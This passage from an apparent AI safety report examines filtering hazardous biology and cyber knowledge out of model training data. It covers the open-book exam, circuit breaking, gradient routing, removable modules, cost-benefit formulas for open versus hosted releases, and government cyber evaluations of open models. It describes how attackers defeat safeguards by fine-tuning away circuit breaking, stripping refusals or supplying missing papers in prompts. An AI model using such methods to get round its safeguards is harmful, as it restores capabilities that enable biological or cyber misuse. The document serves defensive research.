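Filtering keeps the data out of the model, and the proposed access controls would complement it by keeping the data from people who want to add it back through further training. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this could make it safer to publish the weights of biological models and reduce the need for complicated safeguards inside them.

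The controls would apply only to newly created data, not to data that are already public. As Axios notes, nobody can recall high-risk data once they reach the open web. The viral proteins used to restore the filtered models for under $80 would remain public.

The main benefit would come from data from experiments not yet done, especially those that link changes in a virus to changes in its behavior. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies a lack of such functional data, rather than of sequences and structures, as a current barrier to more capable models. Functional data are also expensive to produce and require expertise, so an attacker could not easily replace them.

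This scheme assumes that models need functional data to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise it if models could generalise well enough from limited kinds of data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites experts who doubt that excluding pathogen data would do much to limit the worrying abilities, because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

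The protein study partly supports each side. When the team removed only some viral families, predictions worsened mostly for those families, so the models needed data from a family to predict its proteins well. But further training on laboratory measurements that the filter had allowed closed 63% of the original gap between the largest filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the permitted data were only a partial substitute.

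### The cost to public health

Unlike filtering a single model's training data, restricting the data itself affects every researcher who wants it, whether or not they use AI. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak.

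*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic blog post, points out that this exception would be hard to time. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response, and vaccine developers were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Some of the most useful early experiments, such as those on how mutations help the virus escape antibodies, would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4. An expert panel would have had to release the data before anyone knew how serious the disease was. An exception that took effect automatically when a new human disease appeared would avoid the delay but would also open the data when their potential for misuse was high.

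Delays are a problem outside emergencies too. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, Bloomfield and colleagues note. The researchers want an independent board with clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, and public money for secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models. The rules would also need to apply in every country with major biological laboratories, since data published in one country are available in the others. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) has since proposed a tiered system for the US government's biological data, to replace the incompatible agreements that agencies now use.

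The proposal would also bar researchers from taking a model's raw weights out of the secure environments if the model was trained there on highly hazardous data. Vaccine researchers could still train and use such a model inside the environment, but its developers could not publish it as an open-weight model.

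## When a filtered model is given the missing information

Governments could make new pathogen data hard to get, but much of what developers filter out of a language model's training data is already in published papers. Filtering limits what the model learns before release, but a user can still give it a paper without further training, by pasting the paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool that finds it.

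### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with an exam in two versions. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the collection on hazardous biology and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They also told Claude to avoid making the correct answer the longest one, as it often is in WMDP. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

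The filtered model did little better than chance when it had to answer from memory, but it nearly matched the unfiltered model when it was given the missing information. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may come from combining what a model reads with what it already knows, which would explain the remaining gap.

The exam was easier than real research because the model always received the right abstract and nothing misleading. A search engine also returns irrelevant and mistaken pages, and a model that knows no virology may not know what to look for or which of two protocols to trust. But the models tested were small, had no training as assistants, and answered one question at a time. A current agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself, can search again when the first results are poor. The exam shows that filtering leaves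 the ability to read intact, but it doesn't measure how much a filtered agent would help in a real project.

That help depends heavily on how much of the missing information the user can supply. Let *s* be the share of it that the user can find. Let *r* be the share of an unfiltered model's help that the filtered model gives when it has the text, and *k* the share it gives without the text. The share of the original help that remains is then

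*f* = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *k*

If *r* is 95% and *k* is 10% (invented numbers), a novice who can find a fifth of the material gets 27% of the original help, while a specialist who can find nine-tenths gets about 87% with the same filter. The formula is a simplification because it treats the pieces as interchangeable, when one missing step can hold up a whole project.

### Circuit breaking, and both attacks together

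Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, covers part of this gap. Developers train small sets of extra weights at several of the model's layers to do the scrambling. The activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. For hazardous text, the training turns this arrow until it is at right angles to its original direction. Later layers that relied on the original direction then receive almost no signal along it.

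Circuit breaking scrambles the model's processing of the subject whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. In the open-book exam, filtered models with circuit breaking and the variant with latent adversarial training both resisted giving the correct answer, even though the abstract contained it. A vaccine researcher who supplied the same abstract would presumably get equally poor answers.

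None of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. This is unsurprising, since tampering easily removes circuit breaking, and the supplied text then makes up for what the filter took out. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. This works best when an attacker has to get past all the safeguards at once, or when somebody notices the failed attempts. But someone who holds the weights can work on one safeguard at a time, in private, for as long as they like.

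### Who controls the documents

A host that runs the search tool can see the model's queries, block certain sources and screen the results. A user can still paste in a paper found elsewhere, but the host's classifiers then check both the pasted text and the model's answer.

A filtered model's ability to use information it is given can even be useful to a host. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge in separate databases and give the model access to them only when it is serving trusted users. This would restore much of the missing knowledge for a virologist, for example, without giving it to anonymous users. The model must be able to use what it retrieves, so the host would have to leave out circuit breaking or switch it off for trusted users.

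A user who downloads the weights chooses the search tool and the documents, and can keep both on a private machine. An outside search engine may log the queries, but its operator can't see what the model does with the results. *The Open-Weight Problem* repeats a warning from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models can be "used without oversight", and surveys what developers might do about it.

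The problem Wei raises about search tools is therefore worse for a publisher of weights, which loses part of the filter's benefit and can't fall back on monitoring.

### Does someone who can search need the model?

O'Brien's team answered this in a 2025 footnote, arguing that if a model has to look up the dangerous information, it probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly.

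The open-book exam fits this argument rather well. Claude wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so a model that answers them correctly gives its user only information the user could have read there. This weakness of filtering would hardly matter if attackers needed only isolated facts.

But a model can also read hundreds of papers, compare their methods, write code and find out why the code failed. Somebody who has all the sources may still lack the time or skill to use them. Everyone in Anthropic's planning trial could search the internet, and access to Claude Opus 4 still raised the average score from 25% to 63%. The trial doesn't show how much of the increase came from what Opus 4 had learned in training, which a filter might have removed, and how much came from its skill in organising what it found.

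In autumn 2026, O'Brien withdrew much of the footnote's reassurance. He wrote that he had judged models too much by the chatbots of summer 2025. Even though he has access to the sources and knows how to code, he still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock.

He also worried that his paper had presented filtering too favourably. He thought it should have put more weight on the finding that filtering is not enough for open models, since attackers can fine-tune them or supply the missing information. The paper did report both weaknesses, so he was correcting only its emphasis. Some of the publicity in 2025 made stronger claims than the paper. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025) quotes Stephen Casper, who led the project with O'Brien, as saying that the filtered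 model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." That claim is hard to reconcile with the results, since the model's scores rose during fine-tuning and it could answer the questions once it had the abstracts.

O'Brien's evidence is one researcher's experience of programming with a hosted model that has extensive knowledge of the subject. Because an agent can test a program much more easily than a change to a virus, his experience is more relevant to cyberattacks than to biological weapons. It still undermines the general claim that a person who can search has little to gain.

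The change matters most for open models, because nobody can watch an agent that runs on the attacker's own machines. At the time of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open models trailed hosted ones by only six to twelve months. If the gap is still about that size, attackers will soon be able to get the kind of help O'Brien describes without supervision, if they can't already.

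A trial with three groups could measure how much of this help a filter prevents. One group would have only a search engine, the second a search engine and a filtered agent, and the third a search engine and an otherwise identical unfiltered agent. All three would work on a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. If their average scores are *S*, *F* and *U*, the share of the agent's help that survives filtering is

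*f* = (*F* − *S*) / (*U* − *S*)

If *S* and *U* are Anthropic's 25% and 63%, and people with a filtered agent scored 50%, *f* would be 25/38, or about two-thirds. The filter would then have removed about a third of the help, even from people who could look things up. If they scored 60%, it would have removed only about 8%. In these terms, O'Brien expected in 2025 that *U* would be close to *S* for people with good search tools, leaving little help for a filter to prevent. He now expects a wide gap, and thinks filtering will close less and less of it as models improve.

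### Stronger methods, and how companies present filtering

O'Brien thinks a robust safeguard would have to keep an open-weight model from learning the hazardous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He believes this requires basic research because more computing power and existing techniques won't solve the problem, and he wants companies that publish weights to invest in that research now.

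In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and added steps of gradient ascent between the ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights in the opposite direction from normal training, and here it made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers, an attacker had to fine-tune the 1-billion-parameter model on over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was meant to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

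A twentyfold increase would turn a $50 attack into a $1,000 one, if the result carried over to larger models and to hazardous biology. That is still affordable, although finding 20 times as much suitable text could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. The result is also about the cost of retraining, and a model that is slow to learn medicine that way might still be able to use a medical paper in its prompt. Checking this would require a test like the open-book exam.

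O'Brien also worries that companies will present filtering as a complete solution. Another participant in the discussion, who had seen little about filtering from open-model developers, asked which companies were doing this. Moonshot is the obvious candidate, but it has disclosed its filter's limits. The filter made headlines for curbing K3.1 Pro's hacking ability while leaving most of it in place, and Moonshot published the unflattering figures itself. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), the company also acknowledges that the model can still identify security flaws, and claims only that it is less capable at this than other advanced models.

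### Could a model work out the missing facts?

When O'Brien announced the 2025 study, one commenter objected that a filtered model might not need the documents, because it could reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science. It might fail when a user asks for a bomb by name but succeed when the user describes the physical effect they want. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove most of physics and chemistry from the training data or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for ordinary use.

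The objection assumes that the model can reason its way to something new, which the commenter admitted language models had been bad at. Recovering removed knowledge might be easier than true invention, though, because general text contains what the commenter called "shadows" of it. News stories and novels mention bombs, and textbooks explain the chemistry, so a model may only have to combine them.

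The objection also assumes that a model can work out the missing information by reasoning alone. Another participant in a later discussion pointed out that humans once worked out every existing dangerous technology for themselves. But they had laboratories and years of failed experiments to learn from. A protein of 500 amino acids has 9,500 possible single changes and about 45 million possible pairs of changes, and general principles won't reveal which few alter a virus in a particular way. Explosives are easier to work out from textbook chemistry. The objection is strongest for computer security, where much of the skill is ordinary programming, and weakest for the biological details that O'Brien's team filtered out.

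The evidence is indirect. K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking ability could come from working out the missing knowledge for itself, but Moonshot's tests can't separate that from knowledge the filter missed. In the protein study, the models partly made up for the missing data, but only after further training on permitted data. O'Brien's filtered models scored at chance on the cloze questions, which suggests that they could not reconstruct the answers. But those models were small and had no opportunity to reason at length, so their scores are weak evidence about a model that can work on a problem for hours.

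A proper test would compare two large models that are identical except that one had a harmless but specialised subject filtered out of its training data. Researchers would turn off search, let both models reason without a limit, and ask for the missing knowledge indirectly, as the commenter proposed. Some questions should have answers that follow from general principles, while others should ask for arbitrary facts that reasoning could not produce, such as the result of a particular experiment. If the filtered model got the arbitrary facts right, the filter must have missed some documents. If it got only the derivable answers right, and did so more often when it had longer to reason, it would be reconstructing what the filter removed.

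Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether re-derivation is a growing problem. In Rathi and Radford's small models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. If re-derivation becomes important, that gap should start to narrow at some larger size, first on questions that a model can answer by reasoning.

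## Keeping the knowledge in one version and out of another

Wei's dilemma arises when one model has to serve everybody, because a filter that keeps knowledge from an attacker also keeps it from a virologist. A developer could instead host a full version for vetted users and publish the weights of a version without the hazardous knowledge. Training a large model twice from scratch would be very expensive, but researchers have proposed two ways to get both versions for little more than the cost of one.

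### Branching

O'Brien suggested the first approach in his 2026 reply to Wei. The developer pretrains one model on filtered data and copies it. One copy gets the usual assistant training and goes to the general public. O'Brien guessed that it would be enough for more than 99% of users, even if its knowledge of a sensitive subject stopped at about the first year of a PhD. The other copy first continues pretraining on the documents the filter removed, and only people who have registered in advance, such as biologists, can use it. O'Brien proposed this for two groups of users, but a company could also publish the weights of the first copy and host the second.

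Branching works because a filtered model can still learn the missing subject, and the developer already has the text that the filter separated out. Branching therefore conflicts with attempts to make filtered models harder to retrain. If a developer branched from a model treated with the suppression method that Glarou and Jaggi tested, retraining would be as slow for the developer as for an attacker.

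The second copy may also learn the subject less well than a model trained on it throughout pretraining. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested this with models of 800 million parameters. They trained a base model on general text, then trained each copy on one specialist subject, mixed with general text to prevent forgetting. The copies performed about as well as models trained separately on filtered data, although the whole set took no more compute than one ordinary model. But each subject had only about 40 million tokens, so the test provides little evidence about teaching a model a whole science late in training.

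The developer also has to run two complete models, one of which may have few users. Roland and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving the base model unchanged and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each subject. Using one adapter at a time worked well, but performance generally fell when they used several together.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

The second approach puts the dangerous knowledge in a known part of the model, which the developer can delete. It relies on a change to the way training adjusts weights. After the model predicts a token, the training procedure calculates a gradient for each weight, a number that shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update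 is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

A weight with a mask of 1 is updated as usual, while one with a mask of 0 still contributes to the prediction but isn't updated. If the developer sets the mask to 0 for nearly all the weights whenever the text is about virology, the model can store what it learns from that text only in the few remaining weights.

Cloud and colleagues found that this also worked on related text they had not labelled. In one model, they confined what it learned from the word "California" to one of the many numbers passed between layers. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Once the reserved weights help predict related text, there is less error left for the other weights to learn from. This could make missed documents less of a problem than they are with a filter, where every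 weight can learn from them.

The virology test was crude. The researchers reserved a few neurons in a 700-million-parameter model for 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology papers, but a short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two virology documents, far fewer than an attacker would use, the error was still 0.182 above its original level on virology and only 0.032 above it on web text.

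### Removing biology from a small model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and tried to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and treated the articles in three ways:

- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model made the prediction, but only the reserved weights learned.
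- On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- On everything else, all the weights learned normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the resulting model with models trained on filtered data. A narrow filter removed biology articles, and a broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text as well as these models do. A high figure means the model predicts that text poorly, which is the goal for biology but a drawback for the other subjects.

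| Subject | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Removable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filters have negative figures in the last row because the filtered models were trained on more general text in the time saved. The model with removable weights lost much less neighbouring science than the one with the broad filter, but much more than the one with the narrow filter, which had already removed most of the biology. Shilov and colleagues concede that these figures might make filtering look practical. But like Rathi and Radford, they worry that a much larger model could learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses.

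To measure the effect of missed documents, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the weights they kept, whereas a filter would have let all of it through. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

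The reduced biology model was about as hard to retrain as a filtered one. It took 350 steps of fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as the ordinary model. Filtered models took 350 steps with the broad filter and 325 with the narrow one, while a model treated with an unlearning method after pretraining took 50. Still, 350 steps is less than 4% of the 9,689 used to train the model.

The full version was less successful. Before the deletion, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, a penalty of 85%, because most of its weights could not learn from biology articles. It would be a poor assistant for the vetted virologist. When Shilov and colleagues let more of the weights learn from these articles, the full version's penalty fell to 30%. The reduced version's penalty on biology was then 88%, lower than with either filter. A developer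 therefore has to choose between a full version that is better at biology and a more thorough deletion.

### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland and colleagues added a separate small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. With four subjects, the layer's output is

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + … + *m*₄ × module₄(*x*)

Here *x* is the layer's input, the core is the part every version keeps, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 16 possible versions from a single training run. Training separate filtered versions of a frontier model would be prohibitively expensive, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes this joint work with the company AE Studio.

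When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from the text. Anthropic describes the core as frozen during this step. In the main experiment, however, the core also learned from about half of the specialist text. This improves the model's general abilities but puts some of the sensitive knowledge where the developer cannot delete it. On general text, the researchers sometimes switched on a random module so that the core would work with or without one.

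They first tried the method on children's stories, treating topics such as alien encounters as the sensitive subjects. With the alien module off, the model continued a story about a strange whirring noise with tiny robots in the fields instead of a visitor from space. The scores below give the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would produce equally good predictions, so 1 means no loss.

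| Method | Other stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Topic removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branched copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules came very close to matching separate filtered models, but neither method removed much in absolute terms. A score of 0.77 means that the reduced model predicted stories on the missing topic as well as an ordinary model with 77% of the training. Much of what helps a model predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it can learn from any story.

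The 800-million-parameter models learned from web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modules again performed about as well as filtering. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed more of the specialist knowledge as size increased, with little loss elsewhere. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from specialist text, so they lose more without it. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a task.

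Larger models also appeared to resist fine-tuning better, but the test became easier to pass as models grew, because the simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens on each removed subject. That was roughly a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest ordinary model, but only 0.2% of the text used for the largest. O'Brien's team had attacked its filtered models with about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more text would recover some of the knowledge.

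The modules outperformed filtering most clearly when labels were incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half the training data for a 400-million-parameter model, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, where a lower score means more knowledge was removed. General performance was slightly lower with modules, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. If the advantage in removal holds for large models, a developer could use a less thorough classifier and still remove more knowledge than filtering would.

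The result for cybersecurity probably doesn't extend to hacking. The sensitive text was research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the general data included a lot of ordinary code. A model could be bad at predicting these papers and still be able to find a flaw in a program. Cloud and colleagues hoped that routing could remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering, but they acknowledged removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

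All these methods have to start before or during pretraining. Hazardous knowledge is much harder to separate once a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move such knowledge into removable parts of an existing model. After the researchers deleted those parts, the model still scored 64.3% on WMDP, and they needed a separate clean-up to remove what remained.

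### Hosting one version and publishing the other

If either approach works on large models, it would remove much of the critics' objection to filtering open models. A vaccine researcher could apply to use the hosted version, which would keep its virology knowledge, and the publisher could filter the open version more strictly because fewer scientists would depend on it. Filtering would still hurt researchers who need both the knowledge and the weights, for example because they cannot send confidential data to a host. A publisher with no vetted hosted service could not offer the full version to anyone.

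Branching may be simpler for a developer that needs only these two versions. Roland and colleagues' fivefold reduction in training compute comes from replacing five separate filtered models, and branching also avoids most of the compute those models would need. Removable modules make more sense for a host that wants to give virologists and security engineers different abilities, or that doesn't trust its labels.

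No company is known to have released a pair of models made this way. Anthropic has not used removable modules in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives the long training that turns a large model into an assistant. A developer could delete the modules first and train the public version separately, but would have to pay for that training twice.

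People could still retrain the published version or put the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to protect against such prompts no better than filtering does. The full version would still be worth stealing, and modules could make the theft easier. In Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model, each module has about 351 million weights, or 7% of the model's size. If the public version has the same core, a thief needs only that module to restore the missing subject. Training the two versions separately after the split might make the stolen module work less well in the public version, but nobody has measured by how much.

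## Weighing costs and benefits for each release mode

A developer that makes only one version of a model has to decide whether the harm a filter would prevent is worth the useful knowledge it would remove. Filtering pays when

*H* × *q* × *e* × (1 − *s*) > *C*

The letters stand for:

- *H*, the expected harm if the model had no safeguards, meaning the chance of serious misuse multiplied by the damage
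- *q*, the share of that harm that gets past the developer's other safeguards, such as classifiers and account bans
- *e*, the share of the remaining harm that the filter prevents, allowing for attackers who retrain the model or give it the missing information
- *s*, substitution, the share of the prevented harm that happens anyway because would-be misusers switch to an unfiltered model of similar ability
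- *C*, the loss to legitimate users, in the same units as *H*

The table applies the inequality to one model and one filter in three situations. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | *H* | *q* | *e* | *s* | Harm prevented | *C* | Does filtering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 100 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 10 | No |
| Public weights, no substitute | 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
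| Public weights, good substitutes | 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 | No |

Hosting makes the filter worth a twentieth as much, because the host's other safeguards already stop 95% of the harm. For the filter to pay, they would have to let through more than a quarter of it:

*q* > *C* / (*H* × *e*) = 10 / (100 × 0.4) = 0.25

Theft could raise *q* to 0.25, but only if it were fairly likely. If the weights have a chance *p* of leaking to the public, the average value of *q* is 0.05 × (1 − *p*) + *p*, which reaches 0.25 when *p* is about 21%.

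The answer is just as sensitive to *H*, which nobody knows how to measure well. If there are no substitutes and the other figures stay the same, filtering is worthwhile for the open model once *H* exceeds 25 and for the hosted model once it exceeds 500, so the release mode changes the answer only when *H* is between those values. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic could kill millions might put *H* well above 500 and want hosts to filter too, even if they agree with Wei about how well classifiers work.

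### Which terms are in dispute

For hosted models, Wei thinks *q* is small because Anthropic's classifiers work well, *e* is small because a model can look up what it never learned, and *C* is large because an effective filter would remove a lot of biology and chemistry. O'Brien replies mainly that *q* is close to 1 once the weights are public, because the people who would do most of the harm also have the most reason to strip out the refusals. He also doubts that *C* has to be so large if the developer replaces the removed documents with harmless ones from nearby fields. He has moved towards Wei's view of *e* since seeing what agents can do with outside information.

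A publisher of weights can object that *s* is high. If misusers can already get a better model elsewhere, releasing another adds little risk. Moonshot relied on a similar argument when it aimed to keep K3.1 Pro from extending the absolute frontier of cyber capability.

A broader filter raises both *e* and *C*. Suppose a narrow filter has an *e* of 0.2 and a *C* of 2. When good substitutes are available, it prevents 4 units of harm for the open-weight model at a cost of 2, so it is worthwhile, unlike the broad filter in the table. For the hosted model, it prevents only 1 unit, which is still less than the cost. A publisher facing many substitutes may therefore do better with a narrow filter than with none.

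### Could a misuser switch to another model?

Researchers can study substitution by testing the models a misuser might switch to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Moonshot had not yet published the weights. Their results therefore give some idea of what the release would add to the open models people already had.

ExploitBench, one of the two tests, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. According to NIST, K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, previously the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks, scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

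The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through, and the model was given initial access.

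If Moonshot had kept all of this ability out of K3, a misuser could have switched to GLM-5.2, which scored about three-quarters as high as K3 on ExploitBench and got about two-thirds as far into the network. These ratios suggest an *s* of roughly 0.65 to 0.75, but they probably overstate GLM-5.2's relative ability, because the later steps of the network attack take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out. The institutes report no complete attack by GLM-5.2, so for someone who needed one, *s* was close to zero. A single value of *s* for all misuse would hide this difference.

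The leading US models were much more capable than K3, but a misuser would find them poor substitutes because the public versions have safeguards, which the institutes switched off for the test. A hosted model should count towards *s* only to the extent that people can get past its safeguards.

The absolute frontier is a lenient standard for an open release because hosted models set it. An open model can stay behind the best hosted ones and still give unsupervised users capabilities they didn't have before. Even after Moonshot's cuts, K3.1 Pro did much better on ExploitBench than GLM-5.3, Z.ai's later model, although a DeepSeek model beat both on Moonshot's internal test.

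### How far open models trail hosted ones

Estimates of the gap between open and hosted models help show how long a lack of substitutes might last. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* paired each of two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with an earlier hosted model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

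The research organisation Epoch AI makes similar comparisons for cyber ability and for its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the estimates.

| Source | Date of estimate or models | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
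| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't establish a trend, because the two organisations used different tests and models. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. Both found that open models reach a given level of cyber ability within months of hosted models. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

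For biology, there is less evidence on substitutes. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities. Guerra's comparison of open models with frontier models suggests that *s* could be high, but her interview includes no scores.

A short gap also weakens the case for filtering a hosted model. If an open model with the same knowledge appears six months later, a misuser can use that model instead of trying to get past the host's classifiers. Setting *s* to zero in the table therefore made filtering a hosted model look better than it is.

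For a publisher of weights, however, the more relevant gap is the time between the release of its model and the release of the next unfiltered open model of equal ability. If one open publisher is far ahead of the others, its filter could matter for longer than the figures above suggest, but if several are level, it may matter for only a few weeks.

### The first dangerous open model and later ones

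Timing matters because substitution changes after release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misusers would rely on an open model for 24 months before something better replaced it, and that another publisher releases an unfiltered equal after six. For the first six months *s* is 0, and for the other 18 it is 1. Its average is

*s* = 1 − 6/24 = 0.75

With the table's other figures, the filter prevents 10 units of harm but has drawbacks worth 10, so it only breaks even. It would prevent 20 units if the equally capable model arrived after a year, and none if that model were already available on the day of release.

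The publisher of the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of capability has the strongest reason to filter its training data. Later publishers have less reason because misusers can use the first model instead, unless its publisher filtered well enough to prevent that.

This calculation may undervalue delay, because it treats harm as equally likely in every month. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open models as "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the most capable hosted models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A vulnerability that defenders fix during those six months no longer helps attackers afterward. A filter that delays dangerous ability in open models would extend the preparation time, and some of its benefit would last after a substitute arrives. Six months is less useful against a biological weapon, since developing vaccines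 and stockpiling protective equipment usually take longer.

High substitution can also discourage the filtering that would reduce it. Suppose two publishers are about to release equally capable models, and *s* is 0.8 if only one of them filters. The first to filter prevents 8 units of harm at a cost of 10, which does not seem worthwhile. If the other then filters too, misusers have no equivalent unfiltered model to switch to, and the total harm prevented rises to 40 for a combined cost of 20. Each publisher could reasonably decline to go first even though filtering both models would be worthwhile. A common standard would solve this problem only if it covered publishers in every country that produces capable open models.

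### Do open models inherit a hosted model's gaps?

The safeguards on hosted models may also affect which substitutes become available. Developers often train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than on general tests. Because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking, and a model trained on them would learn little about it.

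If so, a host's classifiers indirectly filter its imitators' training data. They would reduce misuse of the host's own model and also make open substitutes less capable, which would lower *s* and make filtering more worthwhile for other open publishers.

The evidence for this is slight. The accusation against Moonshot is unproven, and the institutes did not test where K3's weakness came from. The Decoder argues that the high scores of US models with their safeguards off support the explanation, but those scores would be the same if Moonshot had simply done less training on security tasks. Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a small model on a larger model's answers, one with classifiers screening the answers and one without, and comparing the copies' hacking skills.

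Even a real gap may not last. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement, including what the company calls "emergent cyber capabilities", came from further training. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. An open model could therefore start with the gaps left by a host's classifiers and fill them through practice during further training.

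### What legitimate users lose

Legitimate users can switch models too. An unfiltered open model that is good enough for someone planning an attack may also be good enough for a virologist. *C* should therefore include only the value that legitimate users cannot easily get elsewhere. In the table's last row, if they could replace 80% of the lost value by switching, *C* would fall from 10 to 2, and a filter that prevented 8 units of harm would become worthwhile. When misusers and legitimate users switch at the same rate, switching doesn't change whether the filter is worthwhile.

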